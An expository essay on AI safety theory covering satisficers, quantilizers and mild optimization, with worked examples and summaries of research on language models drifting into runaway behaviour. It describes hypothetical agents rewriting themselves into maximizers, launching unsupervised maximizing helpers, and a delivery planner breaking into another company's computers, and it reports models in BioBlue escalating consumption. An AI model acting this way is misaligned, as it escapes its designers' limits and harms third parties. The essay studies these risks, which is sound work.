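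$$\text{stay a satisficer: } \tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 9 = 8.5$$

$$\text{become a maximizer: } \tfrac12 \times 8 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 9$$

Only the switch reaches 9, so she rewrites herself. Armstrong added this case to the post as an example in which rewriting is the only good strategy.

That claim is slightly too strong, because Sally has to change something but doesn't have to become a maximizer in general. She could also raise her threshold to 10, or simply commit to refusing the first prize, and either would give her the same expected 9 paperclips.

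The case also assumes that she takes the first acceptable prize. Under rule (b), once she has won the toss, taking the 9 and holding out for the 10 are both acceptable. If she chose between them at random, she would expect 9.5 after a win and 8.75 before the toss, which is still below the threshold. Any chance of taking the 9 puts her below it, so to meet the threshold she must commit to holding out for the 10 before the toss.

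This happens only if her threshold falls in a narrow range. The table assumes she takes the first prize that meets her threshold.

| Threshold | Expected paperclips as a satisficer | Expected paperclips as a maximizer | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.5 | 9 | Both |
| 9 | 8.5 | 9 | Only becoming a maximizer |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | Neither |

If her threshold is 10, she turns down the 9 paperclips anyway. She has a reason to change only if her threshold is above 8.5 and no higher than 9.

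The title of Armstrong's post says that satisficers "want" to become maximizers, but in the table Sally doesn't have to become one at either threshold. With a threshold of 8, she may become a maximizer or equally well stay as she is. With a threshold of 9, she prefers becoming a maximizer to staying the same, but she can make a smaller change instead.

A commenter asked why a satisficer with good enough prospects wouldn't remain one. Armstrong answered that remaining a satisficer might not meet the threshold, because if it always did, the agent would be content to stay one and never get anything done. But this answer compares becoming a maximizer only with doing nothing. A satisficer can also carry out an ordinary plan, such as making ten paperclips, and if that plan meets the threshold, the satisficing rule gives it no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer.

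### Judging single moves or whole policies

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it approves of building another agent that decides the way it does. The entry *Reflective stability* defines a stricter property. An agent is *reflectively stable* in some respect if any agent it builds or rewrites itself into will think similarly in that respect. An agent that cares only about paperclips is normally stable in that respect, because an agent with other goals would make fewer paperclips. Researchers call the study of which properties last through such changes "tiling". Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for expected utility maximizers.

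Arbital's *Other-izing* classes satisficing as consistent but not stable, because a satisficer approves of building any agent it expects to reach the threshold, whether that agent is another satisficer or a maximizer. In 2017 Armstrong denied that satisficing is even consistent, because in some situations a satisficer would rather become a maximizer than stay as it is.

Whether Sally is consistent depends on whether she applies her threshold to single moves or to whole policies. If she judges each move as it comes, she will accept the 9, and because she foresees this, she disapproves of staying as she is. If she judges whole policies before the toss, refusing the first prize has an expected value of 9 and accepting it has 8.5, so she adopts the policy of refusing and follows it. She then has no need to rewrite herself, and she would approve of a successor that chose the same way.

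The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has two terms that describe this gap. A plan is *rationally choosable* if choosing it would be rational when the options are whole plans. It is *rationally implementable* if the agent could rationally follow it at every step. If Sally must take the first acceptable prize, refusing the 9 is choosable but not implementable.

Arbital's claim that some formulations of satisficing approve of similar satisficers is compatible with Armstrong's claim that a satisficer sometimes won't. Arbital's claim is true of satisficers that judge policies and keep to them, and the game show is an example of Armstrong's.

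An agent that follows *updateless* decision theory judges whole policies in advance and then sticks to its chosen policy whatever it learns. Armstrong concluded from the game show that an updateless satisficer would already behave like a maximizer, but this is true on the show only because the threshold equals the most that Sally can expect. With a threshold of 8, both policies pass and she may follow either. A commenter made this point, noting that the satisficer's original tie-breaking rule still applies when several strategies pass. Armstrong added that an updateless satisficer with limited computing power might become a maximizer as a precaution if it doubted that it could work out every strategy in advance.

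Judging policies doesn't make a satisficer stable. Its rule still allows it to become a maximizer, and because a maximizer would rarely change back, the chance that it has switched could grow large over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a satisficer picks a new policy every day, and that each pick has a one in a thousand chance of turning it into a maximizer. If a maximizer never changes back, the chance that the agent has switched is 63 percent after 1,000 days and over 99 percent after 5,000. An agent that keeps the first acceptable policy it finds runs the risk only once, so a designer who relies on satisficing for years needs to know how often the agent picks again.

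The rule equally allows changes for the worse. In Arbital's example, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 has a policy worth 0.98. It may replace this policy with a lottery that follows a worthless policy up to about 3 percent of the time and the original one otherwise. Because the rule itself doesn't favor maximizing, any tendency towards it must come from the threshold being hard to reach, a preference for easy policies, or the fact that maximizers tend to stay maximizers.

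### Building a maximizer instead of becoming one

Designers could stop an agent from editing its own code, but it might still write other programs. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was the real problem, because building a maximizing helper to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to meet a threshold. The helper may then keep running unsupervised after the satisficer is satisfied. Another commenter noted that a helper nowhere near a maximizer could also be extremely dangerous, such as a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself.

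The parcel-delivery system that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success could write a small planning program and tell it to make that chance as high as possible, because this is the simplest instruction. The satisficer itself might have used the ordinary route, but the program would break into the other company's computers to gain the last half a percentage point. Building the program would be acceptable under the satisficer's rule, since the chance of success would be well above 95 percent.

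Arbital compares a satisficer that builds a maximizing helper to a clever person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work. Building the AI takes only limited effort, so a limit on the agent's own effort doesn't prevent this. It is also hard to say what counts as a helper, since even a thermostat forces one part of the world to a particular temperature. Arbital concludes that a seemingly mild satisficer is sure to stay mild only if all its thinking runs on fixed, known algorithms that never maximize and it builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. Few useful AI systems would meet both conditions.

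Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* that a proper sub-agent should respect the main agent's other needs. A helper that builds walls should keep improving them only when those other needs have had enough attention. The main agent might also consider the side effects before it launches the helper. This would work for an agent with many bounded goals, if it passes them all on to the helper. But the parcel system has only one goal, and a break-in doesn't count against it.

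### When the target is out of reach

With a threshold of 10 paperclips, Sally has no acceptable option before the toss. Rule (b) doesn't cover this case, so the designer has to decide what the agent does when no option meets the threshold. It could do nothing, lower the threshold as Simon's decision-makers do, or get as close to the threshold as it can. An agent that gets as close as it can is maximizing expected utility for as long as no option meets the threshold. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a satisficer below its threshold could make the same decisions a maximizer would.

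A satisficer can also respond to an impossible target by never settling down. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that plays slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull pays 1 or 0. The agent scores machine $i$ by

$$I_i = \rho_i(\bar r_i - S)$$

and always plays the machine with the highest score. Here $\rho_i$ is the machine's share of past pulls, $\bar r_i$ is its average payout so far, and $S$ is the target.

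Suppose the agent has pulled machine A 80 times for an average of 0.7, and machine B 20 times for an average of 0.8. With a target of 0.6, A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Both machines are good enough, so the agent stays with A, which it has tried more, even though B has the higher average. With a target of 1, A scores −0.24 and B scores −0.04, so the agent moves to B. When every machine falls short of the target, the formula favors the machines the agent has tried least.

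If the averages stay at 0.7 and 0.8, the agent with a target of 1 never settles on B. It keeps giving 40 percent of its pulls to A and 60 percent to B, because that split makes each machine's share times its shortfall from the target equal. It averages 0.76 per pull, while an agent that always plays B averages 0.8. The agent keeps exploring heavily, but it doesn't act like a maximizer of its winnings.

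Shinriki and colleagues simulated this with eight machines with randomly drawn odds and averaged 1,000 runs. With the target fixed at 1, the agent's total loss compared with always playing the best machine grew linearly. A version that lowers an excessive target as evidence comes in lost less. The lowered target stays just above the best average seen so far and moves closer to it as evidence against the other machines builds up, so the agent comes to favor the best machine, as a maximizer would.

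SAT-UCB+, another rule in the same simulations, instead falls back on UCB1, a standard method for getting the highest total payout, when no machine's average reaches the target. If the target is impossible, it behaves like UCB1 nearly all the time. So three satisficing rules with the same impossible target can explore forever, settle for less or try to maximize, depending on the fallback their designers chose.

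With slot machines, endless exploring only wastes coins. But a capable agent that keeps trying untried options because nothing yet is good enough might be more worrying than one that settles on the best option it knows. Shinriki and colleagues also cite foraging studies in which animals that expect to get too little food tend to prefer variable food sources, while animals that expect enough prefer reliable ones.

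### Whether the result is built into the definition

One commenter called Armstrong's argument a tautology that is unfair to satisficers. On this view, Armstrong gave the agent a maximizer's utility function and then added satisfaction as an outside restriction that the agent has no reason to keep. The commenter compared this to modeling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and lives under laws he can switch off whenever he likes. If the agent values being satisfied, the commenter argued, its utility function should include that.

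The game show turns out differently on that reading. Suppose Sally values each outcome at its number of paperclips or 9, whichever is lower, as in rule (c). Ten paperclips are then worth no more to her than nine, so her expected utility is 8.5 with either prize and she has no reason to change.

In other cases, a satisficer with capped utility would refuse to become an uncapped maximizer. The maximizer would give up 9 certain paperclips for a 90 percent chance of 1,000, and the cap makes that gamble worth less to the satisficer than the 9 paperclips.

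Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped utility function is already a maximizer, so both kinds of satisficer either are maximizers or tend to become them. He thought the rest was a dispute about words. That seems mostly right about the word "satisficer", but the two kinds of agent are dangerous in different ways. A capped maximizer may go to extremes to make sure of its nine paperclips, as Arbital's car-painting AI does with its one pink car, but it doesn't want a universe full of paperclips for its own sake. An argument that a satisficer will start to pursue unlimited $U$ applies only to the other kind.

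The same commenter proposed an agent that gets a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. The agent would strictly prefer not to become a paperclip maximizer, because that would push the expected number above 11. Armstrong called this another maximizer with a bounded utility function. That would be true if the range applied to the number of paperclips in each outcome, but the commenter applied it to the expected number. In 2017 Armstrong showed how much difference this makes.

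### Agents that keep expected utility within a range

Armstrong's post *Agents that don't become maximisers* is about agents that maximize $f(E[U])$, where $f$ neither always rises nor always falls. In its example, three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and $f$ is 1 if expected utility is between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise. Somebody will remove one action at random, and the agent will then choose between the other two. It can commit in advance to a choice for each of the three possible pairs, which gives eight policies.

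| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Expected utility | Between 4 and 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | No |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | No |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | No |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | No |

Only the first two policies pass, and both are circular. The first takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. No agent that maximizes expected utility over these three actions would choose this way, because it would have to rank them in order. Choosing at random from the remaining pair also passes, with an expected utility of 5. An expected utility maximizer could accept that random policy only if it were indifferent between all the options, but then it would also have to accept the other six policies.

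This agent doesn't become a maximizer of $U$, because the maximizer's policy has an expected utility of 8.33, which is above the agent's accepted range. An ordinary satisficer has no upper limit, so if it accepts some policy, it must also accept every policy with a higher expected utility, including the maximizer's.

In this example the agent doesn't need to rewrite itself. It can wait to see which action disappears, then take 5 if it is still available and toss a coin between 0 and 10 if it isn't. Armstrong says this works only because of the particular numbers. If the utilities were 0, 4 and 11, and the 11 disappeared, no choice could bring the expected utility above 4, so the agent would want to settle its policy in advance. In the comments he describes the design as highly unstable and likely to turn into something else very fast, though not directly into a maximizer.

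The range doesn't prevent extreme actions either. Armstrong admits that the agent may mix an extreme policy with a wasteful one so that the average falls within the range. Suppose a machine has to keep the dial's expected setting between 8 and 12. It could turn the dial to 10, the best setting by the true value, but it could also leave the dial at 0 with 90 percent probability and turn it to 100 with 10 percent probability. The expected setting is again 10, but the expected true value is −44, and one time in ten the machine does as much damage as a maximizer. When a commenter worried that such an agent might gather endless resources to make sure it stayed in its range, Armstrong replied that the design neither requires nor prevents this, so it isn't really any better than a satisficer.

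Some goals also give an agent a reason to stay ignorant. In one of Armstrong's examples, an agent wants its confidence in some claim to be between 40 and 60 percent, and a videotape would settle the question. If its confidence is already in that range, its best move is not to watch the tape.

### Drift in language models

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) is the nearest thing to an experiment on bounded goals turning into unbounded ones. It tested two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on simple control tasks lasting 100 steps, with ten runs for each. In one task, the model had to keep a single level in a simulated body close to its target by deciding how much to eat at each step, while random changes pushed the level up and down. Both models mostly succeeded.

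With two such levels, both models regularly let one of them rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first level within about ten units of its target of 100 throughout. From step 31, it added 15 units to the second level, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount by five nearly every time. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units in a single step, and the second level finished 10,978 above its target. In another run, it managed both levels well for about 40 steps and then let one drift to 227 above target.

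Something similar happened when the models could harvest up to ten units per step, split between two resources, each worth less the more of it they had collected. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it put everything into the first resource. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint that balance is beneficial improved the results but didn't eliminate the failures. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post about the work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that some runs succeeded to the end, but models that went wrong usually didn't recover.

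Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble runaway optimizers. The models did behave like maximizers in some ways, but they weren't maximizing the reward in their instructions. That reward fell when a level went too high, so a maximizer would have stopped eating and waited. The models weren't maximizing consumption either. Food was unlimited, so a consumption maximizer could have asked for a billion units in the first step instead of adding five at a time.

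Copying a recent pattern seems a better explanation, since "five more than last time" is easy to continue. In a separate task about harvesting a renewable crop, GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation. It was still doing so at step 100, when the crop had reached its maximum and a model with a general tendency to maximize would have taken more.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose list pattern-copying as one of four hypotheses. The others are that models fall back on a "more is better" assumption from reinforcement learning, that training adds up rewards in a way that lets one goal substitute for another, and that long repetitive tasks shift the network's internal state. They make no claim about which is correct. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract proposes pattern-copying but does not explain why the runaway behavior appears only when there is more than one objective.

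The drift looks more like a habit that forms within a single conversation, though training may have made such habits likely. The models couldn't change their code or instructions, and only the record of their earlier moves grew, so this isn't the kind of self-modification Armstrong described. Researchers could check by removing the record, which the models didn't strictly need for the tasks. If the drift disappeared, that would favor pattern-copying over a built-in preference for more. They should also test newer models, because nobody can infer from these two how current ones behave over 100 steps.

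Models may also change their own targets. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had language models play slot machines. The models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could set their own target amounts and bet sizes. In some responses after a loss, the model reset its goal to winning back the original stake and used this to justify a much larger bet. Unlike Simon's falling aspiration level, the new goal led the models to take more risk. But the researchers warn that their measure of "goal escalation" is close to circular when the prompt tells the model to set a target.

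### Where open-ended goals might come from

Jemal Young took the opposite view of current models in a February 2026 LessWrong question, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* According to Young, they are satisficers that finish a task and stop, and they don't seem to reason about removing any remaining doubt that they succeeded. The idea that an agent will become a maximizer to reduce its uncertainty therefore has no empirical support so far.

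Young suggested three other routes to open-ended goals. Developers might train models on tasks that have no end. They might use rewards that keep adding up, with no final reward and no penalty for taking longer. Or training might happen to produce a network that searches internally for ways to meet an open-ended objective. Young thought the last route very unlikely, because that objective would have to outlast each training episode, do better than simpler habits, and survive any penalty for wasted computation.

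In all three, the open-ended goal comes from training, and no satisficer examines its own rule and decides to replace it. Armstrong's argument concerns an agent that can redesign itself and considers doing so. Evidence that today's models stop when they finish is therefore only weak evidence about that argument.

One reply to Young was that models stop mainly because they lose track during long tasks, and that the same values in a more capable model would produce maximizing. If so, models should become less willing to stop as they get better at long tasks, which researchers could measure. Another reply was that people will probably build AI systems that they can tell, in effect, to make things really great for humanity. A system that did this capably would act on an open-ended goal from the start, whether or not satisficers tend to become maximizers.

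The same commenter argued that indifference is rare, because a mind comparing two options usually has at least some reason to favor one. If that holds for trained AI systems, few of them will meet rule (b)'s requirement of being indifferent among all the policies that pass a threshold. Once such a system had done its task well enough, its behavior would depend on preferences that nobody wrote into the rule.

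## Decision rules built to limit optimization

A decision rule meant to replace maximizing has to get tasks done, or nobody will use it. It also has to avoid extreme options, and it shouldn't let an agent replace itself with a maximizer. A satisficer that accepts every policy above a threshold can get tasks done, but it also permits extreme policies and successors that maximize.

### Trying less hard and changing less

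Arbital calls the aim *mild optimization*. A mild optimizer with one car to paint pink would paint it and stop, because it would have no drive to improve its score in the twentieth decimal place. Taylor et al. (2016) ask how to design systems that don't optimize more than they have to. They note that many AI systems were mild only because they lacked resources and capabilities. Developers can rely on those limits less and less as the systems improve. Game developers already limit some programs on purpose. People who play chess against a computer want a challenge but also a chance of winning. That goal is hard to specify, so developers restrict how deeply the program searches.

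*Low impact* is a separate property that limits how much a system changes beyond its task, and a system can pursue it without being mild. For example, Taylor et al. point out that an AI building a house while minimizing its effect on the world might keep the owner out, because an owner who moved in would affect the local economy and raise the AI's measured impact. A mild optimizer would put less pressure on a flawed measure like this one. But mildness isn't enough either, because a system that barely tries might still find an easy plan with enormous side effects. Arbital therefore favors combining mildness and low impact with a small goal that the system can clearly achieve.

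### Drawing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such rule, the *quantilizer*. The designer chooses a fraction $q$ and a base distribution $D$, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and draws one action from that part at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) compares the result to a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

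With $q = 0.1$, the agent picks from the top tenth of what the person might have done. Actions that were more common in the base remain more common within that tenth. If $q$ is 1, the agent just imitates the base, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer over everything the base could produce. In symbols, the probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the cutoff} \\ \text{whatever probability is left} & \text{if } a \text{ is at the cutoff} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it} \end{cases}$$

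The action at the cutoff gets only the share that still fits into the top fraction, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this property as a lemma:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every } a$$

The guarantee about harm follows in one line. Let $h(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does and that the utility function leaves out. It can be zero but never negative. Then

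$$E_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_D[h]$$

If imitating the base would do an average of 2 dollars of hidden damage, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does an average of at most 20 dollars. The rule is attractive because nobody needs to know what $h$ is, and people can't list in advance everything their utility function omits.

Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee gets more expected utility than a quantilizer. If a rule makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base, and all the hidden harm comes from that action, the rule does more than $1/q$ times the base's expected harm. A rule that meets the guarantee for every possible $h$ must therefore give each action a probability of at most $D(a)/q$. A quantilizer gets the most utility possible under that limit because it raises the best actions to the limit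 first, then the next best, until the probabilities sum to 1.

### Two bases for the dial

The dial from the earlier sections, whose true value rises to 10 and then falls by 5 per notch, shows how much depends on the base. Suppose the base puts 99 percent of its probability evenly on the settings from 0 to 10 and 1 percent evenly on those from 11 to 100. Each ordinary setting then has a probability of 9 percent. A random draw from this base has an average true value of

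$$0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times (-217.5) = 2.775$$

The top tenth by proxy score contains all the extreme settings, which make up 1 percent of the base, and the 9 percent at setting 10. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ therefore turns the dial to 10 nine times out of ten and to an extreme setting one time in ten. Its average is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-217.5) = -12.75$$

The harm of a setting is the amount by which its true value falls short of its proxy score. All of the harm comes from the extreme settings, and the expected harm rises exactly tenfold, from 2.73 under the base to 27.3 under the quantilizer. The guarantee holds, but the quantilizer does far worse than the base because its average proxy score rises by only about 9, while the expected harm rises by about 25.

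Suppose the base puts only 0.01 percent of its probability on the extreme settings. The quantilizer picks one of them once in a thousand choices. Otherwise it picks 10, or sometimes 9. The average true value of its choices is about 9.7, compared with about 5.0 for the base. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer beats the base as long as the base puts less than about 0.24 percent of its probability on the extreme settings.

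| $q$ | Average proxy score, 1% on extremes | Average true value, 1% on extremes | Average true value, 0.01% on extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base itself) | 5.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.64 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.55 | −12.75 | 9.7 |
| 0.01 | 55.5 | −217.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.001 | 96 | −420 | −12.75 |

With the first base, the best choice of $q$ is 0.64, which barely improves on imitation. With the second, $q$ can be much smaller before the harm outweighs the gain. A quantilizer's safety depends on its base, and someone who sees only the proxy scores can't tell which base they have. The scores in the second column keep rising while the true value collapses. *Embedded Agency* describes this as a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

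In 2023, Alex Altair asked on the forum LessWrong why quantilizers don't also cut off the top of the distribution. On the dial with the first base, a rule that skipped the top 1 percent and drew from the next 10 percent would average 9.9. It would also keep the tenfold limit on harm, since no setting becomes more than ten times as likely. But to choose the cutoff, the designer has to know how much of the top is harmful, and someone who knew that could probably write a better proxy.

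Taylor et al. consider choosing the base the main problem with quantilizers. A random action from the top 1 percent of the base has to be likely to solve the task, while a random action from the whole base has to be safe. Under a uniform base, every option counts as ordinary, so the base offers little protection. On the dial, a quantilizer with a uniform base and $q = 0.1$ averages −417. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about power-seeking also covers quantilizers with a uniform base.

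A base distribution drawn from human behavior protects much better against harmful plans that people would find bizarre than against harmful things they do regularly. MIRI's example is an AI tasked with reducing cancer rates, which might score well by making people die of something else first. Hardly anyone would propose that as a treatment, so a quantilizer would seldom choose it.

### Best-of-n has almost the same guarantee

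Best-of-n sampling obeys a similar bound. It can return a particular answer only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the answer's probability under the base. By the same one-line argument,

$$E_{\text{best of } n}[h] \;\le\; n\,E_D[h]$$

With the first base, the best of ten random settings has an expected harm of about 26.5, just under the limit of 27.3. In the earlier example of a model that writes a hack 2 percent of the time, the best of four answers was a hack almost 8 percent of the time, and the limit was 8 percent.

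Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ have the same limit on harm, but the quantilizer chooses higher-scoring options on average. If no two options tie, its choice beats 95 percent of the base on average, compared with about 91 percent for best-of-10. A developer can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers and picking one of the best 100 at random. This becomes impractical when $q$ is very small, because finding a one-in-a-million answer takes about a million draws. A developer who wants such answers needs a targeted search, which is harder to keep within the limit.

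A limit on KL divergence doesn't give this protection. Suppose an answer has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution, and training raises it to 1 percent while keeping the other answers in proportion to each other. The divergence is only about 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence would have $q = 0.86$ and could make that answer at most 1.16 times as likely. Divergence averages over all answers, so a huge increase in one rare answer adds little to it, while the quantilizer's limit applies to each answer separately. Carey makes a related point about agents that maximize a weighted sum of utility and closeness to human demonstrations. Such an agent can settle on a single action, and nothing limits the harm if people almost never take that action.

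### When ordinary actions have large hidden effects

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects can only be bad. Carey asks what happens without this assumption. In Carey's framework, an agent's true performance is its proxy score $U$ plus a hidden part $I$, and the demonstrations that make up the base lose at most $k$ from the hidden part on average. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's performance is at least

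$$E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

The dial with the first base lands exactly on this floor, since 14.55 − 27.3 = −12.75.

If the hidden part can be very good but never worse than some fixed loss, either pure imitation or pure maximizing gives the best guarantee, and no quantilizer in between does better. If it can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only imitation gives any guarantee.

Suppose, for example, that half of the base's actions have a hidden effect of +1,000 and the other half −1,000, so that imitation has an expected effect of zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ picks only from that half and loses 1,000 every time. The expected harm has only doubled, from 500 to 1,000, as the bound allows, but the benefits that offset it are gone. Taylor had noted this weakness. It could matter in practice because ordinary actions may have large,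 unforeseeable long-run effects, both good and bad.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple environments in which the agent's proxy differed from its true goal:

- A car stuck between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right.
- A one-legged robot had to keep hopping forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward.
- A pinball player had to score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the proxy was the plain game score.

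Each quantilizer learned by imitating the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy. Agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed it in all three environments, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments.

Of the three, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, because the hidden part there could only be a penalty. The poor result may have come from a shortage of data. There were 3,835 demonstrations for the robot but only 380 for pinball, and the top 1 percent of 380 is fewer than four games. The guarantee covers a quantilizer that samples exactly from its base distribution, and a network trained on so few games only approximates one.

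Quantilizing also offers little protection when the options react to being selected. In the discussion of Carey's post *When to use quantilization*, someone suggested paying teachers for passing a test-score threshold instead of for the highest scores, so that good teachers would have less reason to teach to the test. The reply was that if teachers can game the measure without restriction, nobody has shown that the amount of false performance among them has a limit.

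### Many choices in a row

The factor of $1/q$ applies to a single choice. If an agent with $q = 0.1$ makes two separate choices, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as under the base. After ten choices, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely. This matters if the harm comes from the combination of actions. If the harms of separate choices add up instead, the total is at most ten times its usual size, because each choice does at most ten times its usual harm.

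Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute. Its base is a fair coin toss between the two, and $q$ is one half, so the agent always takes whichever action it ranks higher. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs the resulting file as a program. Each trade is ordinary and at most twice as likely as under the base, yet over a million minutes the agent can write any program of a million bits. Under the base, the chance of producing that exact program would be one in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

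One solution is to quantilize once, over whole policies instead of single actions. The limit of $1/q$ then covers the entire run, however long it lasts. But the agent has to spread its selection over the entire run too. Keeping the top tenth of policies guarantees 3.3 bits of optimization power, which is a lot for one choice but very little across a million trades. The number of policies also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a program can't list and rank them all.

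Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) avoids the computational problem by replacing the unknown harm with an unknown penalty in the reward for each step. This in effect assumes that the harms of different steps are independent. The resulting policy needs no memory of earlier steps, and a program can compute it in polynomial time, so quantilizing over many steps is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. However, the independence assumption excludes the kind of harm in the trading example.

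*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) also studies quantilizing agents that act over many steps. It leaves open how such an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns.

### Whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer

Building a maximizer can be an effective way to satisfice, but MIRI argues that it isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it, even if doing so would increase its expected utility. Arbital agrees, and considers this the most important idea in Taylor's proposal. *Embedded Agency* is more doubtful, and says that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

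A numerical example helps reconcile the two positions. Suppose one in a million of the base's actions launches a maximizer, and that these actions rank at the very top. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer takes one of them once in 100,000 choices. The agent still ranks them highest, and it takes them rarely only because the base contains so few. Over 1,000 independent choices the risk is about 1 percent, and over 100,000 it is about 63 percent. If the base comes from programmers, the proportion may be much higher, because programmers routinely write software that searches for the best answer. If 2 percent of the base's actions launch a powerful search, the quantilizer may launch one 20 percent of the time.

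Arbital's case rests on a different view of quantilizers, in which quantilizing maximizes expected utility for an agent that believes an adversary can make some outcomes terrible but can't make the base distribution bad on average. The adversary could ruin any outcome that is very unlikely under the base distribution, so the agent would avoid relying on one such outcome. It would also have a reason to object to a maximizing successor, which would aim at a single outcome that the adversary could ruin.

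That reason exists only if the agent's own beliefs include this suspicion of unlikely outcomes. A program that ranks sampled actions by an ordinary utility function and draws from the top tenth has no such suspicion, so it scores possible successors by expected utility and ranks a maximizer highest. Whether quantilizers reject maximizers therefore depends on whether the designer builds the caution into the agent's beliefs or only into the last step of its procedure.

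### Lost performance and competition

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that satisficers and quantilizers would significantly reduce performance because they restrict an agent's planning and execution across the board, and that their benefits are unlikely to justify this loss. Taylor et al. apply a similar standard, calling solutions unsatisfactory if they are prohibitively expensive in practice.

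A quantilizer protects least against harm on tasks that people rarely manage. If one in 10,000 of the base's actions would cure a disease, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of about 0.0001 to be confident of choosing one, and the limit on harm is then 10,000 times that of the base. A similar worry on Arbital is that if good long-run outcomes are very unlikely as things stand, a quantilizer would tend not to reach them.

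Competition makes it harder to stay cautious. A developer that has settled on $q = 0.1$ can raise its proxy score by lowering $q$ to 0.05, and so can its rivals. Each further reduction raises the score again, and a developer that can't measure true value can't show that caution is worth the lost business. The quantilizer's mathematics doesn't help, because it leaves the choice of $q$ to the designer.

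MIRI's summary mentions one reply, *targeted-impact* quantilization, which keeps the agent's impact low within a restricted domain without requiring low impact everywhere. Another is that some tasks don't need much more than human performance. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey lists what has to be true of such a task:

- Doing better than the human demonstrator by a small factor has to be enough.
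- People must have put everything important into either the utility function or the demonstrations.
- The AI mustn't make unseen benefits rarer.
- The utility function has to reward the better actions enough to make it worth departing from imitation.

Carey hoped that some pivotal tasks would qualify but thought the question was still open. LessWrong's entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

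### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig, drops the utility function. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more quantities. For example, the aspiration might be to buy ten apples or oranges in total and pay at most ten euros, with no preference for more fruit or a lower bill.

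The agent has a model of its environment and passes the aspiration down from step to step. Suppose it has to bring home six apples on average. It can go to an orchard that has an even chance of being open. If the orchard is open, the agent can pick up to 12 apples, and if it is closed, a stall at the gate sells up to 4. The agent can therefore achieve any average from 0 to 8 by going there, and six is three-quarters of the way up that range. When it arrives, a maximizer would take 12 apples or 4, depending on whether the orchard is open. This agent instead aims three-quarters of the way up whichever range it finds, so it takes 9 apples if the orchard is open and 3 if it is closed, for an average of six.

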